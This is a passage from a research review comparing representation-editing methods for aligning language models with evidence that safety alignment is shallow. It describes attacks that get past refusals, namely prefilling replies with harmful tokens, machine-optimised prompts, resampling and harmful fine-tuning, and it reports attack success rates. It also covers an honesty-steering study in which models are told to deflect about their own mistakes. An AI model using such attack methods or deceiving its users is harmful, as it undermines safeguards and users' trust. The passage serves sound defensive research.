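| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +11.3 (+44.2) | +17.4 (+9.1) | 0.0 (+4.2) | +1.0 (+1.0) |

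AlignEZ improved on the base model in 14 of the 16 cases, with a mean net win rate of 7.2 points. Its results on hostile prompts ranged from −2.2 to 9.2. CAA's average was slightly higher, at 7.4 points, although Adila and colleagues conclude that AlignEZ consistently outperforms the other editing methods. CAA's effects also varied more. It made answers worse in 7 of the 16 cases and better by more than 40 points in two. Developers who can test an edit before using it might therefore prefer CAA, but AlignEZ would be safer for those who can't. AlignEZ also did not use the human labels that went into CAA's vector.

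All these comparisons are with an unaligned base model, which is a weak baseline. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, untuned Llama 2 almost never beat its fine-tuned version. The tests differ, but a net win of 7 points over a base model is clearly far less than ordinary alignment training achieves. Sometimes the edit had almost no effect. On hostile prompts, GPT-4 judged Mistral-Nemo's answers with the edit to be better 4% of the time, worse 3% of the time and otherwise no different.

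The paper gives four examples of improved answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and three of the four are still wrong. Asked for the total price of some books, which comes to $280, the base model said $250 and the edited model said $380, with neater working. Asked how many brothers David has if each of his three sisters has one brother, the base model said three and the edited model said it was impossible to tell. In the third example, the edit stopped the model from praising the user in dozens of near-identical sentences, but the new answer still ignored the instruction to use only words beginning with Y. The fourth improvement is substantial. The base model wrote a thread claiming that global warming is a hoax, and the edited model declined to write one. Tidier answers and a refusal, without better arithmetic, are about what one would expect from an edit that takes little compute if alignment is mostly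 style.

It is also unclear whether AlignEZ finds what people prefer. To check the pairs of answers the model generated, Adila and colleagues had a reward model score both answers in each pair. The "helpful" answer scored higher in 46.4% to 73.6% of pairs, depending on the model and task. The lowest figure, which is below chance, was for Llama-3.2-3B on hostile prompts, where the edit still gained 3.3 points. The highest was for Mistral-Nemo on the same prompts, where the edit gained 1.0. If the edit worked by extracting a preference from the pairs, better pairs should give larger gains, and in these two cases they don't. Generating more pairs probably wouldn't help either, because the answers became worse and more alike as the model generated more of them.

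Two further experiments involve preference training. In the first, Adila and colleagues edited Llama-3.2-3B to be helpful, harmless and funny at the same time. Open-source reward models scored its answers above those of Meta's RLHF-trained version, which was prompted to show the same three qualities. In the second, they trained Mistral-7B with DPO on 1% of UltraFeedback, a large dataset of scored answers, and then applied AlignEZ. In GPT-4's evaluation, the resulting model matched one trained with DPO on 25% of the data. This could greatly reduce the labelling a developer needs, but here AlignEZ supplements preference training rather than replacing it.

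### Steering from a hundred preference pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, went back to the plain steering vector and to labelled data, though very little of it. They remark that most of a model's capabilities come from pretraining, but they argue from geometry rather than from the superficial alignment hypothesis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states of good and bad answers to maths questions lie far apart, and the angle between them is fairly small. They infer that the difference points in much the same direction for every pair, so one vector can serve for all. This inference is weak because a small angle between the two states in each pair does not show that the differences point the same way across pairs.

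La Cava and Tagarelli's method, PaLRS, takes 100 pairs of answers from a preference dataset for maths or for coding. The model processes each answer without its question, so that the resulting vector reflects only the answers. They record the hidden states at the marker tokens after the text, in layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the network, and subtract the means as in the two-dimensional example. This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and marker token. They choose the candidate with the largest inner product with the mean state of the preferred answers, rescale it to the length of that mean state, and add α times the result at every token the model generates.

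Useful values of α went up to 0.8, so after rescaling, the edit could add a vector 80% as long as the average hidden state of a preferred answer. The change is small in that the vector takes few numbers to specify, but it moves the hidden state a long way.

La Cava and Tagarelli tested the vectors on shortened versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval, which asks for short programs. Steering for maths raised the GSM8K scores of all five models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 72% to 82%, Llama-3.2-3B from 62% to 70% and OLMo 2 from 75% to 77%. Steering for coding raised every HumanEval score, and the largest relative gain was 53%, for Mistral-7B, which rose from 15% to 23%. They searched for good data subsets and steering strengths and reported the best configuration for each model, so a developer who has to choose these in advance may get worse results.

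Steering also had side effects. The maths vector lowered Llama-3.2-3B's coding score from 60% to 56% and its scores on five general tests by about 3% on average. The larger models lost very little on those tests. Steering too strongly hurt every model. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B began to deteriorate at a strength (α) between 0.4 and 0.6, while some other models still benefited at 0.8.

PaLRS beat DPO on GSM8K with every model, by about 10% in relative terms, and was roughly ten times faster, taking 31 seconds for Llama-3.2-3B against DPO's 300. But both methods used the same 100 pairs, and developers normally give DPO thousands or more. The experiment shows that a mean difference makes better use of a tiny dataset than gradient training does, but it doesn't compare PaLRS with DPO as developers normally use it.

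All five models had also already been through alignment training. The three Llama models had been trained with RLHF, OLMo 2 with both DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Mistral with supervised fine-tuning. PaLRS improved models that were already assistants at particular tasks. La Cava and Tagarelli did not test whether it could turn a base model into an assistant.

### Learned edits

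A developer with more data can train an edit instead of computing it from averages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*. They based their case for working on hidden states on representation engineering, a research programme that studies and controls networks through their patterns of activity, and not on the superficial alignment hypothesis. They disagree with AlignEZ on one point, because they think a model without alignment training must be explicitly taught what people prefer before anyone can extract the preference from its hidden states.

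Representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF) has two versions. One fine-tunes a single model on UltraFeedback pairs with two opposite instructions, so that it learns to give preferred answers under one and dispreferred answers under the other. The other trains two models, one on the preferred answers and one on the dispreferred answers. Both versions then process the same question and answer under each condition and subtract the hidden states token by token. Finally, they train a LoRA adapter to make the original model's hidden states equal to their old values plus a multiple of the difference. RAHF therefore uses a representation edit as the target for ordinary training, but it is not a representation edit in the strict sense because the adapter changes the model's weights.

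Liu and colleagues tested RAHF on Llama 2 7B, after some initial fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of DaVinci003, RAHF's single-model version won 87.4% of comparisons and DPO won 83.7%. Human judges preferred RAHF's answer to DPO's in 41% of cases and DPO's in 21%. RAHF's margin over RLHF was very large, but the RLHF model won only 44.7% on AlpacaEval, far below the 73.5% of a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone. The reinforcement learning had evidently gone badly, so the comparison with DPO is more informative.

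The researchers also tried leaving out the stage that teaches preferences and extracting the difference directly, as earlier work on representation engineering had done. This lowered scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Labelled preferences evidently added something the model could not supply by itself, which counts against the assumption behind AlignEZ. RAHF needs the full set of labelled pairs, as DPO does, and takes more steps to use them.

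RED (representation editing), from some of the same researchers, does leave the original weights alone. It learns two vectors for each layer, one to scale the hidden state and one to shift it:

h ← s ⊙ h + b

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. With s = (2, 1) and b = (0, −1), a state of (3, 1) becomes (6, 0). A steering vector is the special case in which every entry of s is 1. *Iter-AHMCL* (2024), a paper on reducing hallucinations, describes RED as matching or beating full fine-tuning with far fewer trainable parameters. That is a case for economy, and it would stand even if the superficial alignment hypothesis were false.

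Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, proposed a more flexible edit called LoReFT. They argue from interpretability research, where experimenters had found that particular concepts lie along a few directions in the hidden state and that overwriting those directions changes what the model does. LoReFT learns both the directions and what to write there:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of the matrix R are perpendicular directions of length one. Rh gives the state's current values along those directions, and Wh + b gives the new values. The edit replaces the current values with the new ones and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

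In two dimensions with r = 1, let R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.5) and b = 1. For the state (3, 1), the current value along R is 3 and the new value is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5, so the state becomes (1.5, 1). For the state (3, 4), the new value is also 3, so the state does not change. A steering vector would move both states by the same amount. If W and b are zero, LoReFT removes the state's component along R, as AlignEZ's removal step does when the component is positive.

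LoReFT's flexibility requires more parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, reports that LoReFT has roughly 2r times as many parameters as a steering vector, and that r = 4 or more often works well. At r = 4, that is about eight times as many, but still very few compared with the whole model.

To test instruction following, Wu and colleagues trained LoReFT on UltraFeedback with Llama 2 7B and ran AlpacaEval. They took the results for the other three methods from the RED paper.

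| Training method | Trainable share of parameters | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.93% |
| LoRA | 0.1245% | 81.48% |
| RED | 0.0039% | 81.69% |
| LoReFT | 0.0039% | 85.60% |
| LoReFT, 1,000 examples | 0.0039% | 81.91% |

LoReFT trained about 260,000 parameters, or 0.0039% of a model with nearly 7 billion, and did better than full fine-tuning. With only 1,000 training examples, it still matched full fine-tuning. This is some of the best evidence that a small internal change can make a base model follow instructions, and the 1,000-example result is similar to LIMA's. Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, had a win rate of only 71.4% on the same test. Most of that gap probably comes from the training data, because full fine-tuning on UltraFeedback also beat the chat model easily.

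LoReFT was trained with the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. The edits of Zhang and colleagues use DPO's loss on pairs of answers, but in this experiment neither LoReFT nor RED was trained on rejected answers. Preferences entered only through the dataset, whose compilers had scored several models' answers to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. LoReFT's success therefore shows that an edit can replace the weight updates of supervised fine-tuning, but the experiment still relied on judgments of which answers were good, and it did not compare LoReFT with a model that had preference training on the same data.

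LoReFT did worse than LoRA on problems that need long working. On four sets of arithmetic problems, LLaMA-7B averaged 42.6% with LoReFT and 46.9% with LoRA, and on GSM8K the gap was wider, 26.0% against 37.5%. The average gap was narrower for the 13-billion-parameter model, 49.6% against 51.1%. On commonsense questions with one-word answers, LLaMA-7B did better with LoReFT, scoring 80.2% against 74.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that LoReFT does worse on long answers partly because it edits hidden states only at a few positions at the beginning and end of the prompt, and the influence of those edits fades as the answer gets longer.

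### Edits guided by a learned value function

The methods above fix a vector or a formula before the model starts to answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) present RE-Control, which computes a new edit at every token. They treat the model as a system that moves from state to state, and each edit as a control signal like those engineers use to keep a machine on course. They justify the method by appealing to control theory and the expense of fine-tuning, and do not use the superficial alignment hypothesis.

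The controller needs an estimate of which hidden states lead to good answers. To get one, Kong and colleagues have the language model write several answers to each training prompt and score the finished answers with a reward model. They then train a small network, the value function V, to predict the final score from the hidden state at any point in an answer. At the last token, the training target is the actual score. At every earlier token, the target is V's own prediction for the next token, so training carries information about the score back from the end of the answer to the beginning.

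While the model is answering a user, RE-Control repeatedly adjusts an edit u, which starts at zero, in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest:

u ← u + α ∇V(h + u)

Here h is the state at the last layer. After a fixed number of steps, the model generates its next token from the edited state. Limiting the size and number of steps keeps the state near its original value, which matters because the value function V is reliable only near the states it was trained on. RLHF has a penalty for much the same reason. If V were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and RE-Control would amount to adding a fixed steering vector. Any gain over steering must therefore come from the curvature of V, which lets the direction of the edit depend on the state.

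Kong and colleagues found that RE-Control raised win rates. On HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B's win rate was 57.6% without an edit, 64.3% with a fixed vector and 75.6% with RE-Control. For Llama-3-8B on SHP, a dataset that uses the ratings of Reddit comments as preferences, the figures were 56.3%, 57.0% and 71.0%. A carefully written prompt was sometimes almost as good, giving Vicuna 56.6% on SHP compared with 58.0% for RE-Control. Combining the prompt with RE-Control was best in all four settings they report. RE-Control also slowed generation, by an amount that varied between models. Generating the HH-RLHF answers took Vicuna 0.85 hours instead of 0.60, and Falcon-7B 1.93 hours instead of 0.67. The extra time is needed for every answer the model gives.

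RE-Control avoids retraining the language model but needs a reward model. Kong and colleagues used public reward models trained on human preferences. RE-Control therefore still relies on the human comparisons used in RLHF and replaces only the reinforcement learning. The language models they edited were also instruction-tuned, so they had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, argue that RE-Control wastes information by learning only from individual scores, when the datasets consist of comparisons. They add two terms to the value function's training loss. The first has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss and asks for a higher value at the end of a preferred answer than at the end of the rejected one:

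L = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. The second penalises the squared gap between the value of the model's own finished answer and that of the preferred answer, to stop the value function from rating the model's answers too extravagantly. The comparison term did not work reliably alone. On HH-RLHF it lowered Vicuna's win rate from 85.4% to 82.5% according to one of the judges, and adding the penalty brought the rate back to 85.6%.

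Ashrafi and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 answers per dataset against the human-preferred ones. With both terms, Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and judge, though usually by less than two points. On two datasets that weren't used to train the value function, the gain was about two points. CAST, a steering method that adds its vector only when a condition holds, did about as well as Pref-CTRL on the one model and dataset where they tried it, and two of the three judges scored it slightly higher.

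The Pref-CTRL paper also compares the method with DPO trained using a LoRA adapter, and concludes that the edit matches DPO. DPO had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 combinations. The average gap was just under two points, but with GPT-5.1 as the judge, DPO led every time, by 2.2 to 6.6 points. Pref-CTRL had higher reward scores than DPO on HH-RLHF and lower ones on SHP. The same reward model supplied the scores for training the value function, so this measure should favour the edit if anything. Coming this close to DPO without changing the weights is still a good result, and the comparison is much fairer than one that trains DPO on 100 pairs.

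Some of the answers in the paper also show that a high win rate is weak evidence of safety. When a mechanic asked for more ways to rip off customers, a model running RE-Control recommended charging for parts they didn't need, while one running Pref-CTRL refused and suggested honest ways to earn more. Ashrafi and colleagues picked these examples to show the advantage of Pref-CTRL, so the examples don't show how often it refuses when it should. But RE-Control gave the harmful advice even though the judges had rated its answers above the human-preferred ones most of the time.

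Pref-CTRL uses far more parameters than a steering vector. Its value function has about 34 million weights, over a hundred times as many as LoReFT trained for Llama 2 7B, and the system takes 100 gradient steps for each token it generates. It also needs both a reward model and labelled pairs, so a developer avoids retraining the language model but still has to do all the labelling.

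## The view that small changes leave alignment shallow

Researchers who take the superficial alignment hypothesis as a warning would expect failures like RE-Control's advice to the mechanic. They think alignment training adds a thin layer of good behaviour to an otherwise unchanged base model. The model can still write harmful text, and does so wherever that layer fails. A representation edit that copies only the layer would copy its weaknesses too, even if it worked well on ordinary requests. Most of the evidence for this view concerns refusals of harmful requests.

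### How far into a reply safety training reaches

Lin and colleagues saw a base model and its aligned version converge as a reply goes on, but only along the aligned model's own replies, and its usual reply to a dangerous request is a refusal. Qi and colleagues wanted to know what an aligned model does after a harmful start. They took 330 harmful requests and had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards answer each one. An aligned model and its base model then predicted every token of those answers. At each position, Qi and colleagues computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

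D = Σ p_aligned(w) · log( p_aligned(w) / p_base(w) )

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and both models take as input the request and the harmful answer up to that point. If their predictions are identical, D is zero.

Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, "I" (as in "I cannot") or "Step" (as in "Step 1"). If the base model gives them probabilities of 10% and 90% and the aligned model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence between the models is about 1.76. If, later in the reply, the base model gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the aligned model gives them 50% each, the divergence is only about 0.02. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

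A second experiment shows how much the opening of a reply matters. On its own, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows such an opening. Alignment training can therefore produce good safety scores just by making such openings more likely, and Llama-2-7b-chat did begin 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". However, the experiment did not test whether a model can work out for itself which requests to refuse, as an aligned model must, because the researchers decided when to supply the opening.

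The effect also works in reverse. Llama-2-7b-chat almost never answered the harmful requests when it wrote its own opening. When its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. This is a serious weakness, but even after 40 harmful tokens the model avoided a harmful continuation in 43% of cases, so its safety training affected more than the opening.

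### Why the later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what is missing from the training data. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer almost impossible, the whole answer becomes almost impossible, even if every later token is as likely as before. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't change the probabilities of the later tokens, because people don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to give harmful instructions and then stops. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own replies. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for continuing a harmful answer.

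In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute shallow alignment to the training loss. The loss has one term for each token, and every token is part of the context for later tokens. They argue that the weights that govern the opening therefore get corrections from many terms, while the end of a reply gets a weaker signal, further diluted by the long context. This can be only part of the explanation, because pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and base models learn to write the middle of a text as well as its opening.

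The same paper proposes finding where safety learning is incomplete by looking for "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 of these at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were line breaks, brackets and other formatting. These counts are hard to interpret because probabilities sum to one, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability, even at positions where safety training worked perfectly. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

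Bach and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on the same tokens. At every step of a reply, they lowered the score of each token the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores for it. This exaggerates the differences that alignment training had already made. When the reply began with four harmful tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued harmfully 47.5% of the time without the change and 0.2% with it. Since the method amplifies existing differences, alignment training must have left some tendency to avoid harm at later positions, but it was too weak to prevent harmful replies reliably by itself. The change lowered the model's MMLU score by only 1.2 points, but it requires a developer to run the base model alongside the aligned one for every token.

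### Training that reaches further into the reply

If the training data explain the weakness, different data should reduce it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model trained on the refusal alone, and otherwise the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off partway. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with Llama-2-7b-chat's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour. The table gives the percentage of the 330 requests for which each kind of attack produced harmful content.

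| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request with machine-optimised wording | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated tries with varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Resistance improved most against the attacks that most resemble the training examples, but attacks using machine-optimised wording still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time.

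These results count against part of the warning, because they show that a small change can be deep. 256 examples, very few by the standards of alignment training, changed the model's behaviour far into a reply.

Preference training can also make safety extend further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Averaged over three models, suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with staged training. Bach and colleagues also built their correction into the weights, by training further on 330 harmful examples. In their tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, attacks that supplied a harmful opening succeeded 23.0% of the time against the original model, 0.8% after Qi and colleagues' recovery training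 and 0.5% after their own. Shallow safety seems to be a fault of the usual training method, which developers can correct with modest effort.

### Whether small changes are easy to undo

Alignment that affects every token of a reply might still be easy to remove by further training. But inferring that alignment is fragile because it is a small change requires assuming that small changes are as easy to reverse as to make, which isn't true in general. For example, resetting the combination of a safe changes only a few digits, but a thief who doesn't know the new combination can't change it back.

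The risk depends on what an attacker can access. If the developer has published the base model, an attacker can use that and has no alignment to reverse. An attacker who can only send prompts has to work entirely through text. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train the model further, but only in the ways the service allows.

The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis attributes gains in safety to small reorientations of the directions that govern a model's decisions, according to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026). If only a few directions carry safety behaviour, anyone who can alter the model's hidden states can switch it off. That is a danger for models with public weights, but a user who can only send prompts has no such access.

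The main support for the premise comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, so Ji and colleagues use the compression rate to measure how well a model fits a dataset. They consider a model trained on a very large dataset (pretraining) and a much smaller one (alignment), then on a little new data. They prove that the model's fit to both original datasets gets worse, but that its fit to the smaller one gets worse faster, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast. They compare the two datasets to a stiff and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one more.

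The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and a model fitted to all the datasets together. Developers train on the datasets one after another, so the experiments matter more. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on replies from later ones, and later versions on replies from earlier ones. The second kind of training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama-2-13B on safety data. The two directions also used different replies as targets, so the loss may have been lower partly because the earlier replies were easier to predict.

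The second experiment is closer to the practical worry. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models given more examples in the first stage started out better, but they got worse faster in the second and ended up worse. The decline was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. These models are small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues did not follow one model through all of pretraining and alignment.

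This supports the conclusion that alignment is fragile, but it fits poorly with the argument that alignment is fragile because the changes are small. If that were the reason, more safety training should have made the alignment more durable, but here it seems to have made it less durable.

Huang and colleagues try to explain what happens during such a reversal. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an aligned reply, and work out how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the score. The change has two parts. The driving force comes from the new training data. The rebound force depends on the model's own current probabilities. In a simplified version that ignores how similar different training examples are, the rebound force at one token is

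R = −a · Σ p₊(w)² + (1 − a) · Σ p₋(w)²

where a is the probability that the reply will turn out aligned, p₊ gives the next-token probabilities among replies that turn out aligned, and p₋ gives them among the rest. A negative R pulls the model away from alignment.

The sum of squares is 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.1 if it picks among ten with equal probability. Suppose a is 0.9 and the misaligned replies are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every aligned reply opens with the same token, R = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the aligned replies are also spread evenly over ten tokens, R = −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore lose it much more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

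To test this prediction, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed template to a varied set of styles. When they then trained the models on unsafe replies, those that had learned from less varied data lost their safety faster, even when they started out equally safe. The same happened when the second round of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. So the variety of the alignment data affects how long alignment lasts, an effect that could not be predicted from the size of the change alone.

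The formula also implies that if a is low, R is positive and pulls the model back towards alignment. Huang and colleagues observed this too, when models they had trained to misbehave recovered after a few steps on good data. This is fairly direct support for the idea that a little more fine-tuning can reverse the effects of a little fine-tuning, whether the behaviour it produced was good or bad.

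However, the reversals were not complete. Huang and colleagues trained models on one kind of behaviour, reversed it until the score was about where it had begun, and then repeated the original training. The models learned faster the second time, and a longer first round made the relearning faster still. Safety training that seems to have vanished may therefore be quick to restore, but a model trained to misbehave and then corrected may also return quickly to misbehaving. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data, not DPO or RLHF, and the forces it describes are too complex to measure directly in a real model.

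Qi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that alignment's fragility depends on how the later training is done. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7b-chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose only to 4.6% when they repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that strongly penalises changes to the model's probabilities for the first five tokens of a reply and weakly penalises changes for later tokens. Gemma's rate was 81.6% with the ordinary loss and 1.9% with the new one. The models could still learn harmless tasks with the new loss, although Llama's accuracy on grade-school maths reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

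This defence makes safety training much harder to undo, although it does not extend that training beyond the first tokens. The two kinds of shallowness, being confined to the first tokens and being easy to reverse, therefore need not occur together. In practice, the defence helps only where the developer controls the fine-tuning, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without the protective loss.

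### When style training weakens refusals

Further training can weaken a model's safety even when no one intends harm. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) suspect that a model trained on many harmless requests in a certain style may come to treat the style itself as a sign that a request is harmless, which would be one way superficial alignment could be unsafe.

They first took 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard tests and separated the harmful subject of each from words that only set the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". They then gave 36 aligned models both the full requests and the bare subjects. In 32 of the models, the full requests produced harmful answers more often. The effect was stronger in models that gave more attention weight to the style words than to the subject, with a moderate correlation of 0.456.

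However, reducing a request to its bare subject removes more than its style. A model given only the name of a weapon might reasonably reply with a harmless definition, while "create a list of" shows that the user wants a list. Some of the effect could therefore come from clearer instructions. Xiao and colleagues report that the effect persisted in a controlled test with artificial style phrases, but their fine-tuning experiments are more convincing because they directly varied the style of the training data.

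They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, keeping the content the same but varying the style. A model trained on requests for lists answered harmful requests for lists much more often, and training on requests for poems had the same effect on harmful requests for poems. Putting the style words before or after the rest of the request made little difference. Training on a mixture of styles damaged safety the least, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found about varied data.

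Training Llama on 10,000 poem requests raised the share of harmful poem requests it answered by 39 percentage points. Adding 50 ordinary safety examples cut the increase to 17 points, while adding 50 safety examples that also asked for poems eliminated it. Xiao and colleagues' method of matching safety examples to the training style, called SafeStyle, worked across three models and six styles. Qi and colleagues' protective loss also held the increase to under one point in the poem test, but the model then improved less at writing poems. So a few safety examples in the same style can prevent the damage that a little style training can do to a model's safety, at least when nobody is trying to cause that damage.

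### Edits as a repair for brittle alignment

Those who favour edits can reply that an edit doesn't have to copy the weaknesses of alignment training. A steering vector acts at every token, so it isn't confined to the opening of a reply. Evidence also suggests that an aligned model's hidden states contain information about harm that its output doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted, partway through a reply, the marker tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. A linear classifier could use the hidden states at those tokens to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and it did so more easily the further the reply had gone. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply. In Laubrock's terms, the model represents the harm but does not use the representation to stop. An edit might make it do so. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial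 Knowledge in Alignment* also reports that an add-on at the output layer can restore compromised safety.

The most thorough attempt at such a repair concerns honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake and a user asks about it. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered each one twice, once instructed to report truthfully and once instructed to deflect. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each answer and trained a classifier to separate the honest averages from the dishonest ones, which gave them a direction for honesty and a boundary along it. They then compared three edits.

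- The fixed edit is an ordinary steering vector.
- The target edit changes a token's state only if it falls on the dishonest side of the boundary, and moves it to a set value on the honest side.
- The mirror edit also leaves honest states alone, but reflects a dishonest state across the boundary, so a state further on the wrong side moves further.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, the fixed vector adds 2, and the target value is 2. Three tokens would then move along the honesty direction as follows.

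| Before | Fixed edit | Target edit | Mirror edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The fixed edit pushes a state that was already honest and fails to bring the most dishonest one across the boundary.

On new scenarios, the instruction to deflect lowered the model's honesty score, as judged by another language model, from about 93 to 23 out of 100. The edits raised it to between 62 and 77. They differed more in their side effects. On ordinary requests, the mirror edit won about 42% of comparisons with the unedited model, where 50% would mean no loss of quality, while the fixed and target edits each won about 9%. The target edit did badly because many states on ordinary requests fell near or below the honesty boundary, so it made large changes where none were needed. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the target edit caused no such loss.

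Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty direction in four settings that had played no part in finding it.

| Setting | Measure | No edit | Target edit | Mirror edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a test that puts pressure on models to lie | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us*, a game in which "impostors" must deceive the other players | Games won by the other players | 49% | 95% | 80% |
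| Llama after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In the fourth setting, AuditBench, an investigator tries to identify the hidden behaviour someone has trained into a model. The investigator succeeded in 80% to 90% of cases with either edit as a tool, compared with about 40% with the honesty-steering tool that came with the benchmark.

These results address part of the warning. In the financial-advice and AuditBench settings, the researchers found the honesty direction before fine-tuning changed the model's weights, and the direction still worked afterwards. This suggests it can survive training that changes the model's behaviour, although the fine-tuning in both cases was less extensive than a developer's full alignment training. In *Among Us*, the model had its own incentive to lie, because impostors win by lying. Losing more games is only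 indirect evidence of honesty, because an edit that only made the impostors play worse would have the same effect.

The experiments also show why repairing alignment is easier than replacing it. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had already had alignment training, and the honesty direction came from answers it could already give when told to be truthful. Herbster and colleagues did not try to make a base model honest. They also did not test refusals, which matter most to the argument about shallow safety, or test the edit against attackers who know about it and try to get around it. They cite other work that found different kinds of non-compliance lie along different directions, so one vector may not be enough.

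The model trained on risky financial advice had learned to misbehave on unrelated subjects too, and before the edits, 40.7% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. The edits raised its honesty score above the original model's, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned with the target edit and 20.8% with the mirror edit.

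## The view that alignment training teaches more than style

Advocates of representation editing and critics of shallow safety mostly agree that alignment training changes a model's style. A third group attributes much of this agreement to how the models were tested. For LIMA, URIAL and several of the editing methods, people or language models judged answers to everyday requests, and a well-presented answer can win such a comparison without being correct. Raghavendra and colleagues instead measured the effects of fine-tuning with standard benchmarks, most of which have right or wrong answers.

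### Style is quick to learn, skill is slower

They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of one kind of task at a time. The tasks were school maths, coding, following precise instructions, and questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy roughly followed a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

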